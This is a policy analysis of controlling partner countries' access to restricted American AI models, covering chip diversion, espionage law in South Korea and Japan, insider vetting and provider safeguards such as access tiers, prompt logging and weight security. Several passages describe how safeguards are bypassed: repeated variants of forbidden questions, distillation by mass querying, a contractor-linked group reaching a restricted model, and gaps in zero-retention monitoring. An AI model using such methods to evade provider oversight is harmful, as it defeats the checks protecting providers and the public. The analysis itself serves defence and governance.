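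Neither department has announced charges, and Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* stresses that nobody has established any diversion. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Singapore's police investigated Alice Huang over suspected false declarations about server purchases. They found insufficient evidence that she had committed offences, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. Singapore has barred her from returning and is still investigating the company and six other people. Some American officials suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies.

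The case became famous when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after admitting an affair with her. (They are not related.) The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly that Commerce had still not blacklisted Megaspeed. On 23 November, the day Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang, Commerce added Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its blacklist, the Entity List. These were its first additions since October 2025, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). By then Nvidia had been refusing to sell to Megaspeed for 17 months.

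Megaspeed had known about the investigation since agents walked into its offices, so officials can hardly have delayed its listing to avoid alerting it, as they sometimes do with suspects. The House Democrats are now investigating whether Nvidia influenced Commerce's handling of the case. Even if Nvidia had no influence, the episode suggests that the bureau was not acting quickly on its own information.

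A simple ownership check would also have missed any influence Alibaba had over the Megaspeed group. Megaspeed belongs to Swiftdata, which is registered in Singapore, and the same two people are the only listed officers of both firms. The Financial Times reported that Apex Enterprise Solutions, a newly blacklisted Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, lent money through Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary in 2024. The Malaysian subsidiary pledged its entire business as security, with assets of about $2.1 billion at the end of that year. A lender with such a claim may have considerable influence over a borrower without owning any shares. Alibaba says the blacklisting is a mistake and that Apex never diverted restricted chips. The new duty to look for control as well as ownership might prompt a seller to ask about such a loan, but only if the seller knew it existed.

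Head Topics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, who formerly worked on export controls at the National Security Council, said the blacklisting would have "ZERO effect" because Commerce left out a provision that extends American rules to foreign-made chips. That seems overstated, because a separate rule already covers the most advanced foreign-made chips worldwide, and Megaspeed's known operations are in countries where such chips now need a licence. But it is hard to explain why Commerce omitted the provision from a listing that took two years.

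The government was also divided about the November rule itself. In an unusual disclaimer, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who said they had never seen a bureau rule that the bureau had not written. WilmerHale takes the disclaimer's wording as a sign of a split over whether to issue the rule.

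Partner countries can fairly point to American chip sales to China as well. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. House Foreign Affairs Committee figures, reported in Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*, show approvals for nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. These were approvals, not deliveries, and the chips were not the newest. Still, the total is more than a thousand times the number of H100s that a data centre in Japan can rent to Chinese companies before its supplier needs a licence.

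## Counterintelligence: finding spies, insiders and hidden ownership

American officials investigating Megaspeed started with a company name, an address and a supplier's sales records, and still took about two years to blacklist it. People who look for spies usually start with much less information, and much of counterintelligence takes place before anyone has a suspect.

### From a rumour to an arrest

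Suppose a South Korean power company has an account for a restricted American model, and a foreign spy service wants to use it. The South Korean authorities first have to find out, perhaps from an informant, an intercepted message or a friendly government. Bae Jung-seok, a former counterintelligence director at the National Intelligence Service (NIS), South Korea's main spy agency, wrote in a May 2026 newspaper column that spies who once stole military documents now want chip process diagrams, AI technology and key researchers.

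The authorities also cannot assume that they know who is behind the spying. South Korean police linked half of the overseas technology leaks they found in 2025 to China, according to the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, and a service that watched only for Chinese spies would have missed the other half.

The authorities then warn the people who hold what the spies want, most of whom aren't trained to spot an approach from a spy. "Universities and companies can't judge whether someone is a spy or not," the political scientist Masato Kamikubo said in The Straits Times' *Japan PM's push for counter-espionage law splits parties in snap election*. Specific warnings are the most useful, such as one that names a consultancy that has been offering the power company's engineers paid interviews. But a specific warning may reveal how the authorities found out, so they may be tempted to make it vaguer.

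Before anyone gets a login, the employer or the state vets them, sometimes through a security clearance. Monitoring has to continue afterward, because a spy service can recruit people who have already passed every check. The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom US prosecutors charged in 2024, shows how hard theft by an insider can be to notice. According to the indictment, he copied text from internal files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work in the United States. The uploads began in May 2022, and Google discovered them around the end of 2023. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. His actions each looked ordinary, and a security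 team would probably have had to compare badge, travel and network records to notice anything.

Once investigators have a suspect, they must decide how long to wait before making an arrest. An early arrest stops the leak, but they may lack proof or miss the suspect's contacts. Waiting lets them gather more evidence but also allows more leaks. If the suspect has access to a strong AI model, investigators have good reason to act early, since a thief can do a lot with a working account in one night.

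Prosecuting a spy deters others, but prosecutors may have to describe the secret in court and explain how they caught the spy. Foreign diplomats have immunity, so the government can only expel them. Officials can also quietly cancel the login, move the employee to other work and refuse the contact's next visa application. This protects the government's sources and leaves the foreign intelligence service unsure what went wrong, but outsiders won't hear of it.

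### Who does the work

South Korea divides these jobs among several agencies. According to *New espionage law requires stronger counterintelligence capabilities*, a Korea JoongAng Daily editorial, the NIS conducts counterintelligence operations, the police and the Serious Crimes Investigation Agency investigate, and the Prosecution Office brings charges.

The NIS investigated spies itself until 2024, when the police took over that power under a reform that parliament had passed in 2020 in response to concerns that the agency had abused its authority and violated human rights during criminal investigations. Human Rights Watch (2020) considered the reform too weak because its vague wording let the agency keep collecting information under the National Security Law, which the group called outdated and abusive. In July 2026 the government also dissolved the Defense Counterintelligence Command,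 which had played a critical part in former president Yoon Suk Yeol's martial law, and divided its work among three new bodies.

The Korea Times' *Conditions for Espionage Act to succeed* (2026) argues that these changes have weakened the agencies. It is probably right about the short term, since investigators lose contacts and experience whenever a government reorganises their agencies. But agencies also catch spies less effectively when they spend their time on domestic politics. In February, Asia Today reported predictions that the NIS would decide in practice which spy cases go ahead, because they start from leads it gathers, and that it would clash with the police. According to OhmyNews' *간첩죄 73년 만에 개정... 국정원, 22개 기관 방첩 공조 강화*, the NIS convened vice-ministers and other senior officials from 22 agencies on 18 September to improve coordination. The officials, meeting in person for the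 first time since 2022, made protecting state-funded research a priority.

Japan has moved towards centralised intelligence with a law that parliament passed on 27 May 2026. It created a National Intelligence Council, made up of nine ministers and the prime minister, who chairs it, and a National Intelligence Bureau to serve the council. The bureau coordinates what the police, the foreign and defence ministries and other bodies collect, and may ask them to share information, according to Japan Today's *Japan enacts law centralizing intelligence gathering*. The government planned to give the bureau 700 staff. Its launch at the end of July was controversial (Yeung and Asada, 2026, *Japan is launching its first centralized intelligence agency since WWII*). The law does not provide for parliament to monitor intelligence work, and opposition lawmaker Makoto Oniki warned of "severe and unjust infringements"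 on people's rights if nobody controls the agencies properly.

Taiwan divides counterintelligence among more agencies. The 2015 text of its intelligence law counts the National Security Bureau and three military units as intelligence agencies. It treats the coast guard, the military police, the immigration agency and the Justice Ministry's Investigation Bureau the same way when they handle intelligence matters. The law also requires intelligence agencies to run their own security checks and measures against spies.

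### South Korea's new espionage offence

Investigators can do all of this well and still fail if the country has no suitable crime to charge. Until September 2026 South Korea's espionage offence covered only spying for an "enemy state", which in practice meant North Korea. But South Korean law treats North Korea as an anti-state organisation, not a state, so prosecutors charged its agents under the National Security Act instead. Segye Ilbo's *간첩법 개정안 통과, 70여년 만에 '적국' 틀 깨* concludes that the old provision, unchanged since 1953, could not punish any spy. It adds that no other member of the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, limited its espionage law to enemy states.

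Because of this gap, prosecutors could not use the espionage offence in a 2024 case. A civilian employee of the military's intelligence command had taken 160 million won (about $115,000) for giving its agents' identities to Chinese contacts.

In August 2026 police announced the arrest of two Chinese citizens who had served in China's army. According to the broadcaster SBS, police suspect one of setting up radio equipment in a hotel near Gunsan airport to record conversations between fighter pilots and the control tower. The other ran a military supplies shop near the main gate of the American base at Pyeongtaek, and allegedly recruited Korean employees of the base to take out documents about a joint exercise. The new law would have covered both suspects, but it did not apply to earlier acts, so police used the offence of harming the country's military interests, which carries a minimum of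 three years in prison.

In May a court in Suwon used that older offence to imprison two Chinese citizens who had scouted military sites and airports, one for two years and the other for less. In June a court in Busan gave 18 months to a Chinese student who had filmed a US aircraft carrier with a drone. All three sentences are below the three-year minimum, which Korean judges can reduce for mitigating reasons. But the offence protects military interests, so it would be of little use against someone who stole a commercial AI model.

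The new provision, Article 98-2 of the Criminal Act, took effect on 13 September 2026. It punishes anyone who detects, collects, leaks, passes on or brokers state secrets for a foreign country or an "equivalent organisation", or who helps someone else do so. Sentences range from three to 30 years. Spying for an enemy state still carries at least seven years in prison and can be punished by death.

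Reuters' *South Korea's expanded espionage law takes effect* reports that prosecutors indicted five former Samsung employees in 2025 over the alleged transfer of memory chip technology to the Chinese company CXMT. In a similar case under the expanded law, prosecutors would have to show that the chip process was a state secret, a term the law does not define. Yoon & Yang expect courts to follow a 1997 Supreme Court ruling, under which a state secret is information that is not public, is valuable enough to protect and could endanger national security if disclosed. Bae argues that major industrial technology obviously qualifies even if nobody has marked it secret, though he regrets that parliament did not put this in the law.

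Prosecutors would also have to show that the employees acted for a foreign country or equivalent organisation, under its instructions, at its instigation or in some other communication with it. Kim Hee-rae (2026) writes in *「産業スパイ」の懲役は最長30年…9月から韓国でスパイ罪の範囲拡大* that it is unclear whether a foreign company counts. According to Lianhe Zaobao, a military science professor at Seokyeong University in Seoul expects such cases to stay hard to prosecute because the state must prove a foreign government's involvement. This requirement seems to be the biggest weakness, because a careful spy service would let a company do the hiring.

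The American Economic Espionage Act of 1996 is easier to use here because the stolen information only has to be a trade secret. It allows up to 15 years in prison for stealing trade secrets to benefit entities linked to a foreign government, according to KEI's *Changing South Korea's Espionage Law is Good for Business*. American prosecutors used it against Ding without having to argue that Google's files were secrets of the United States.

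AI providers need to know whether an American company's model could be a South Korean state secret. A list of flaws in South Korea's power grid would meet the 1997 test fairly easily. The weights of an American model are less certain to meet it, although a prosecutor could argue that a rival would use them to attack South Korea. A password would be as hard to protect as a state secret as it is under the technology laws. South Korea's military secrets law, in the Ministry of National Defense (2015) version, has an article that extends it to secrets provided by foreign countries, and parliament could write a similar article for restricted AI.

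Yoon & Yang write that Article 104 of the new law excludes activities involving allied countries, to allow for information sharing and security cooperation. The exclusion presumably applies to spying *for* an ally. If it also applied to spying *on* an ally, the offence would not protect American secrets held in South Korea, so American officials should check the exact wording.

The new offence may lead to longer sentences. Kim cites a prosecution service study of 239 technology leak cases that went to court between 2015 and 2024. Of these, 46 per cent ended in suspended sentences and 24 per cent in acquittals, and most prison terms were between six and 18 months. The maximum penalties for leaking technology were already much higher than that, so the sentences judges impose will be a better measure of the new offence's effect than its maximum penalty.

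Taiwan closed a similar gap in 2019. Its treason and espionage offences had referred to foreign states, enemy armies and enemy states, and none of these terms clearly covered China under Taiwan's own legal system. An amendment to the Criminal Code extended the offences to mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau and hostile forces abroad.

### Japan's debate over a spy law

Japan still has no general offence of spying and relies on its secrets law, in force since 2014, and its newer clearance law. In 1985 public anger forced the ruling Liberal Democratic Party to drop a bill that would have punished people for collecting classified information.

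Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi revived the idea and called legislation a "pressing" issue during the election campaign in early 2026. Her coalition partner supported her, and the Japanese Communist Party opposed any anti-spying law that would infringe basic rights. Masahiko Shimizu, a constitutional scholar, told Kyodo that the existing secrets law made a new one unnecessary, and warned that the authorities might punish people merely for meeting someone they called a spy. Kamikubo wants a new law but complained that the parties cared more about passing one than about its contents.

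Later proposals suggest that he had a point. Takaichi's government set up a panel of 17 experts and plans to finish a national intelligence strategy by spring 2027, then legislate against foreign interference, according to *A National Intelligence Strategy for Japan*. At the panel's meeting on 26 October, the National Police Agency described three kinds of interference: approaching politicians or officials, spreading information to sway opinion, and offering money to influence decisions. Agents of foreign governments would have to register, possibly including political consultants, think tank researchers and advertising staff (Report's *Japan mulls registration of foreign agents under new anti-espionage law* (2026), relaying The Japan Times). Some participants wanted a strict definition to avoid discouraging academic exchange and journalism.

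On 20 November the police agency proposed three conditions for registration, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun. The requirement would apply to agents who act on instructions from a foreign government or similar body, aim to influence Japanese elections or policy for a foreign country's benefit, and carry out activities such as contacting officials. The agency also suggested penalties for agents who deceive or threaten people.

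These rules would help against covert lobbying but would do almost nothing to stop the theft of AI. An engineer at a Japanese bank who sold a foreign intelligence service access to an American model would not be trying to influence an election or a policy, so would not have to register. Japan's existing secrets laws would not cover the sale either, unless a ministry had designated the information. Without that designation, prosecutors would have to rely on trade secret or computer misuse laws. The press often calls the plan an "anti-espionage law", so an American official who knew only the name might think Japan was closing this gap.

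### Five insiders among 10,000 staff

A good law does not help investigators decide whom to suspect. Suppose 10,000 people in a partner country's ministries and companies can use a restricted model, and five of them secretly work for a foreign service. A security check catches 80 per cent of these spies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else.

- It flags 4 of the 5 insiders.
- It also flags 1 per cent of the other 9,995 people, or about 100.

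Investigators therefore have a list of about 104 people, of whom 4 are insiders, or one in 26. The fifth insider is not on the list and now has a clean result on file. For half of the flagged people to be insiders, the check would have to wrongly flag only 0.04 per cent of honest staff, 25 times fewer than it does here.

A second check on the 104 people would leave about four names, three of them insiders, if it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated. The two checks together would miss about two of the five insiders. But real checks tend to make the same mistakes. An insider with no debts and no criminal record will pass both a credit check and a police check, and an honest person with relatives abroad may fail several checks for that one reason. If the checks count relatives in China as a risk, most of the false alarms will fall on people of Chinese descent, a complaint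 that critics also made about the US Justice Department's China Initiative.

Giving fewer people access is more effective. If only 1,000 people can use the model, the same check produces about ten false alarms, few enough for investigators to look into each one properly. If the insiders are spread evenly, nine in ten of them also lose access.

The 80 per cent in this example is generous in another way, because a real service cannot measure its own success rate without knowing how many insiders it missed. A clean record doesn't prove much either. In the first round of Japan's new economic security clearances, 18 officials passed and nobody failed. If insiders were as rare as in the example, the chance of finding any in a group of 18 would be less than 1 per cent, so even a useless check would probably have had the same result.

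### Owners, lenders and backers

Companies need vetting too, which usually means finding the beneficial owner, the real person or state that ultimately owns or controls the company. The checker gets the list of shareholders, looks up the shareholders of any company on it, and continues up the chain.

Whether a check finds a hidden owner can depend on how the checker calculates ownership. Suppose a Chinese state fund owns 60 per cent of a Hong Kong firm, which owns 40 per cent of a South Korean software supplier, and thousands of small investors own the rest of the supplier. The fund's share of the supplier is 60 per cent of 40 per cent, or 24 per cent, just under the 25 per cent threshold that many ownership registers use. But the fund controls the Hong Kong firm, and a shareholder with 40 per cent of the votes will usually win when the other shareholders are small and scattered. The fund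 could therefore probably choose the supplier's directors, even though the register would not show it as an owner.

A more careful check would catch this, because all the links are documented. But it would miss a shareholder who secretly holds shares for somebody else, or a company whose shares change hands a month after the check. A company can also be controlled by someone who doesn't own it. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had pledged its whole business to a lender that Alibaba owned, and a company can depend just as heavily on a single customer or a foreign licence. Washington was apparently worried about SK Telecom because its sister companies did business in China, which an ownership check would also have missed.

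A government can find out more than a private seller because it can demand documents. On 29 May 2026 Japan passed a law to review the security implications of foreign investments, modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Japan overhauls post-war intelligence system amid rising security threats*. Officials can learn about buyers from such a review, but they won't necessarily find a company that has no foreign shareholders and takes instructions from a foreign customer.

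A register of foreign agents could reveal some of that influence. Spies will not sign up, but prosecutors can punish agents for failing to register, which is easier to prove than spying. South Korea had no law against covert foreign influence in November 2024, when Shin So-hyun of the Asan Institute, a Seoul think tank, argued for such a register.

### What a partner can prove

A partner can show its laws far more easily than the results of its counterintelligence. Authorities that quietly block a spy have good reason to keep it secret, but the press often finds out when a spy gets away with something important. Outsiders therefore see more of a service's failures than of its successes.

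Some figures can be public without harming anyone. Yoo Do-jin, a professor of hacking and security at Far East University in South Korea, argues that the government should regularly publish how many investigations it opens under the new espionage law, how many lead to charges and how the courts rule. He mainly worries that investigators could stretch the words "equivalent organisation" to suit themselves. A foreign government could also see from these figures whether anybody uses the law.

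Sharing secret files is more difficult. Some of a partner's best information may have come from a third country, which would have to agree to share it. Working on a case together avoids part of this problem. When American agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed together in June 2025, the Americans could see how quickly Singapore responded and what its officers were willing to ask. The Pyeongtaek case could allow a similar check, since the American military can compare the police account with what it knows about the missing documents. In a joint case, however, the provider sees only how a partner behaves when it knows it is being watched, and both sides choose which cases to share.

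Shared warnings give the provider more opportunities to judge a partner, because they are frequent and their results are visible. If the provider warns a partner that someone has stolen a login at one of its ministries, it can see from its own records how long the partner takes to respond. Speed matters more than it used to. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said after the Five Eyes meeting in August that the time between finding a software flaw and exploiting it had fallen from two and a half years to about ten hours (press conference transcript, 2026). A warning that spends a week in diplomatic channels is not much use, so the partner needs an official on duty at all hours who can suspend an account.

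Burke also said that all his Five Eyes counterparts had changed in two years while the partnership had stayed the same. Such trust exists mostly between agencies whose staff have handled many cases together. South Korea's reorganisations therefore cause problems abroad as well as at home, because foreign services have to get to know new people. Japan's new bureau may make cooperation easier if it gives other governments one office to call.

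To run a stricter test, a provider could give the partner a lead that the provider has already resolved, withhold the answer, and see whether the partner reaches the same conclusion. The partner would probably be offended if it found out, and might doubt whether the provider's other warnings were real.

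## Controlling access inside the partner's organisations

An official can suspend a stolen account after a warning only if the partner knows which account it is and who normally uses it. That depends on how the partner's companies and ministries set up their access. Suppose a South Korean power company wants to use a restricted American model to look for flaws in the software that runs its substations. OpenAI and Anthropic already apply most of the checks the company would face.

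### A power company's request

The company must first show it is a real business with a real need. OpenAI relaxes some safeguards for security work through its Daybreak programme, which has a basic tier called Blue and a stronger one called Red. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an organisation fills in a form and goes through business verification with the identity-checking company Persona, and OpenAI assesses its suitability. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised hacking model, needs a further approval on top of Red. Anthropic's similar scheme has had three tiers since October 2026.

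These checks should stop a shell company with false papers, but they are less likely to reveal that a genuine company has pledged its business to a Chinese-owned lender, as Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary did.

Suppose the power company names 12 engineers as users. Approval doesn't give them access until an administrator switches it on for particular people or projects. It stays off for everyone else, so a thief who steals the accountant's password gets only an ordinary model with ordinary safeguards. OpenAI also lets approved organisations test only systems that they own or have permission to test, and bars them from reselling the access or building it into products for customers. An engineer could still break these rules as a favour to a friend, but if the company has registered only one project, for substation software, a request about a bank's payment system will look out of place.

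When engineers log in, the best defence against stolen passwords is a hardware security key, a small device with a secret that never leaves it. The key responds only to the genuine website, so an engineer who falls for a fake login page gives away nothing useful. OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have one since 1 October 2026, and checks the make of the key when they register it. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI also checks a government identity document and signals such as the state of the person's device. Even so, OpenAI recently had to withdraw access from some individuals because of a fault in its verification process.

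When OpenAI announced the stricter logins, it let organisations attest that their own login systems resist phishing, so it may have to take the power company's word for this. A partner government could help by having its cyber agency inspect the login systems and report the results.

As a further barrier, OpenAI by default accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses on an approved list. Such a list would probably have stopped the criminals who used a stolen API key for three weeks, unless they had also broken into the customer's network. But an intruder who controls an engineer's approved laptop would pass all these checks, as would a bribed engineer.

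Outsiders can also gain access through contractors. In April 2026 a small group on a private Discord channel got into Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company, Fortune (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg. The group reportedly launched no cyberattacks, but it still had access when Bloomberg broke the story later that month. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. Few power companies maintain all their own control software, so this one has to vet its contractors' staff as carefully as its own.

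Once the engineers start work, a limit on requests makes distillation harder. If each of the 12 can send 200 requests a day, the company can send 2,400, and would need about 33 years to match the 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to actors linked to Alibaba. But the Shanghai researchers trained a model on only about 5,000 of o1's answers, a number the company could collect in just over two days. The developer therefore has to check the content of requests as well as their number. Anthropic's Fable 5 passes queries related to distillation to a weaker model, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards*. Tight limits also hinder legitimate work, since an automated scan of a large program could use up 200 requests in minutes.

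An administrator can switch off access if something looks wrong. OpenAI warns that changes to API access can take up to 15 minutes, which is quick, but a thief could still request another exploit during that time.

By then the engineers may have a list of flaws, and none of these checks protect it. An engineer can photograph the screen, and a spy who reads the company's email can find the list without access to the model. The company has to protect the list by limiting who can open it, recording who does, and deleting it after the repairs.

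The company might not need direct access. Since August 2026, Anthropic's business customers have been able to use Mythos 5 to scan their code through Claude Security. They receive a report of each flaw with a severity rating and a suggested fix, but cannot give Mythos other instructions. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that this is much less risky than letting users steer the model. That seems right, since a stolen account would be far less useful for attacking other people. It could still help a thief who had also stolen another company's source code and submitted it as their own.

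### Who keeps the logs

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping one gets through. Anthropic has therefore required 30-day storage of all prompts and answers for its Mythos-class models since 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that only a few approved reviewers can read them, for example after an automated system flags something, and that a log the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

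For the power company, this means an American company or its cloud provider would hold the code that runs South Korean substations and a list of the code's flaws. Anthropic wrote in an August risk report that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The next week, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI previewed an alternative that looks for patterns across requests without OpenAI keeping the content. Customers have to provide storage they control. Anthropic announced a similar system in September, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

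These systems keep the partner's secrets at home, but they weaken the provider's oversight. Under Anthropic's plan, alerts go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. An insider on the power company's security team might receive the alert about their own account. The company could send copies of the alerts to the national cyber agency, which could then tell the American government how many there were and how quickly the company dealt with them, without revealing any prompts.

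Until the new system is available, Anthropic is letting eligible security customers who already had zero data retention keep it when using Mythos 5.2, its strongest hacking model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Until then, misuse spread over many of those customers' requests may go unnoticed.

### Copies of the weights

These controls help little once a thief has the weights, because the thief no longer needs a login. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), describes one such leak. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

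Few partners will receive a restricted model's weights, but a developer may keep its own copy in a partner's territory. OpenAI offers processing in the United Arab Emirates for some models, though not GPT-6.1 Terra, so copies of those models' weights are presumably there.

The first safeguard is to keep the weight files on as few machines as possible, with either no internet connection or a very slow one. A slow connection can still carry the model's answers, because they are much smaller than the weights. Copying one terabyte of weights over a 10 megabit per second connection would take more than nine days of using its full capacity, which somebody should notice. At one megabit per second, it would take three months.

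A thief could also walk out with a disk, so the files should be unreadable without a key. Some processors have a protected area called a trusted execution environment. The weights stay encrypted until the chip has proved to the developer which software it is running, and the developer then sends the key directly to that area. Even the data centre's administrators never see the weights in readable form. Hurel and colleagues recommend this hardware but warn of side-channel attacks, in which an attacker works out secrets from clues such as a chip's timing or power use.

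Under two-person control, nobody can export the files or change the software that protects them without a colleague's approval. A spy service then has to recruit two people or fool the second one. The control fails if colleagues approve each other's requests out of habit, which auditors can check for. Someone who approved 400 requests in a year, most within seconds, and refused none probably wasn't reading them. Auditors can also check the register of copies against what is stored on the machines, but they cannot prove that nobody made another copy earlier.

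The best-known scale for how much security is enough comes from RAND, an American research institute. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should be able to stop:

- Level 1: amateurs
- Level 2: professional hackers looking for easy targets
- Level 3: cybercrime groups and insiders
- Level 4: ordinary operations by the most capable hacking organisations, mainly state services
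- Level 5: those organisations' top-priority operations

Developers and governments have since adopted parts of this approach. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 used RAND's levels to recommend stronger security for more dangerous models. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard, with two-person approval for access to weights and limits on data leaving its systems. The standard was meant mainly to stop criminals and most insiders, not a state's strongest attacks. Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to protect their models against at least non-state outsiders and insiders.

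These commitments mostly concern developers' own systems. A partner's data centre would have to be at least as secure, or thieves would target it instead. For a model as good at hacking as Mythos, that probably means defending against attackers at levels 4 and 5.

### A risk matrix written for testers

Hurel and colleagues rate hosted access and access to weights on the same scale. They wanted to help outside testers examine closed models without causing leaks. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including staff from frontier developers. Google supported the project, and as a developer it has an interest in how much outsiders can see. Still, Hurel and colleagues want testers to have meaningful access, so their work doesn't read like an argument for secrecy.

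Their matrix sets kinds of access against kinds of risk. A high rating means that the access is a main way of carrying out the attack, which would be much harder without it. A medium rating means that it helps considerably, and a low one that it contributes only a little. These are some of the ratings:

| Kind of access | Model theft | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts permission |
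|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model questions | Medium | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Seeing test results | Not rated | Medium | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Reading weights and other internals | High | Medium | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Changing weights and other internals | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Using the computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

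The medium rating for theft through questions looks too low. Distillation depends on asking questions, so the rating should be high by the matrix's own definition. It is probably medium because the category also includes stealing the weights, which questions do little to help with. The workshops also ended nine months before the American agencies warned about distillation. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and expect to revise them.

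The recommended controls are technical, procedural and contractual. Developers are responsible for all the technical controls and share responsibility for most of the others with the testers. The controls include credentials that expire automatically, session logs, rules for storing transcripts, a duty to report breaches, and an assessment of the testers' own security before they get access.

Most of these measures would also work in a partner's ministry. Automatic expiry would be especially useful there, since officials change jobs and nobody may remember to cancel their old accounts. The security assessment would be harder, because a ministry may not let a foreign company inspect its networks, so the partner's cyber agency would probably have to do it.

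The framework fits governments less well in other ways, and Hurel and colleagues left government regulators and law enforcement out of their study. A tester's access ends with the test, but a ministry or power company may need access for years. A developer can sue a testing company that breaks its contract, whereas a foreign ministry might claim immunity or classify the details of a breach. The partner would need to make its promises to the provider government and accept a duty to report suspected losses, like the one in the US–Japan agreement. Weaponisation also appears in the matrix as something an adversary does, but an allied intelligence service might want to use the model to break into other countries' networks.

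### Rationing computing power

Some partners want computing power more than a particular model. *Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute*, a 2026 paper by trade compliance specialist ChangHee Kim, proposes rationing computing power. The paper comes from the partner's side of the debate, since the Korea Economic Institute (KEI) in Washington discloses in its summary that it distributes the paper on behalf of the Korea Institute for International Economic Policy.

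Kim argues that technology now crosses borders through access rights more than through shipments. An engineer in Seoul who can repeatedly run training jobs in an American data centre gains new abilities even if nobody sends a file. European and South Korean data protection rules already generally treat letting someone abroad view personal data as a transfer, even if the data stays on the same server. Under American export rules, giving a foreigner a password or decryption key can count as releasing technology, but Kim writes that the rules do not clearly cover remote use of chips and models.

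He therefore proposes compute quotas, which limit how much computing power a user can consume over a given period. Running 100 chips for two days uses 4,800 chip-hours, while running them for six months uses about 432,000. The November 2026 chip rule, by contrast, counts the power of the chips a customer can use, not how long it uses them. A Chinese-owned company could rent 700 H100s for a year and stay below the rule's 12-million threshold, while another that rented 800 for a week would exceed it with about a forty-fifth of the computing.

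Kim would combine quotas with "Zero Trust", a security principle under which a system checks identity and permission every time someone requests access. The strictest checks would apply to sensitive models, large-scale training and defence work. Ordinary research among allies would face lighter checks, followed by audits. A data centre could give an allied research project a monthly allowance of chip-hours and cut off access automatically once the allowance ran out. It could also bar certain nationalities from training functions. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in June, but a data centre with a few hundred named accounts probably could.

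Kim concedes that computing power is an incomplete measure of risk, because data, expertise and model design matter too. He suggests that the United States and South Korea first test quotas in a few high-risk areas, such as military training and AI for critical infrastructure. Quotas make most sense for training, where a user's capability grows with the hours of computing used. They would do little to control the power company's use of a hacking model, since a corrupt engineer might need only one short session to find a flaw worth selling.

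## Protecting critical infrastructure

Even if every engineer at the power company is honest, an intruder could get at what they learn from the model through networks that other companies run. According to PIPC (2026), a statement by South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission, hackers intercepted payment codes sent by call or text to customers of the mobile carrier KT between October 2024 and September 2025, and 368 customers lost about 240 million won (about $170,000). The hackers had copied the credentials of lost femtocells, small base stations that KT installs in homes and businesses to improve the signal. They used the credentials to connect fake femtocells to KT's network, and customers' phones connected to the fakes. A login code for an AI model sent by text would have been just as exposed. A hardware security key would solve that problem, but the engineers' calls and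 messages would still cross the same network.

Weak networks are also a main reason to share the models. When KISA, the government's internet security agency, joined Project Glasswing in June 2026, the science ministry planned to use the project to support security inspections of other Korean companies and institutions, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government and Corporations Secure Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos'*. KISA lost access about ten days later, so organisations that had never applied for the model lost the prospect of those inspections. Garcia (2026), in *Enhancing Strategic Alignment in Cyberspace Within the U.S.-South Korea Alliance*, cites figures that attribute 80 per cent of the 2023 attacks on South Korea's public networks to North Korea.

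A provider that shares only with secure organisations can exclude those that would benefit most. A large bank with its own security team passes the security check and uses the model to find a few more flaws. A rural water company with old software and two IT staff fails, although the model would find far more flaws there, and those flaws stay open to any attacker with their own model.

### The theft of SK Telecom's subscriber data

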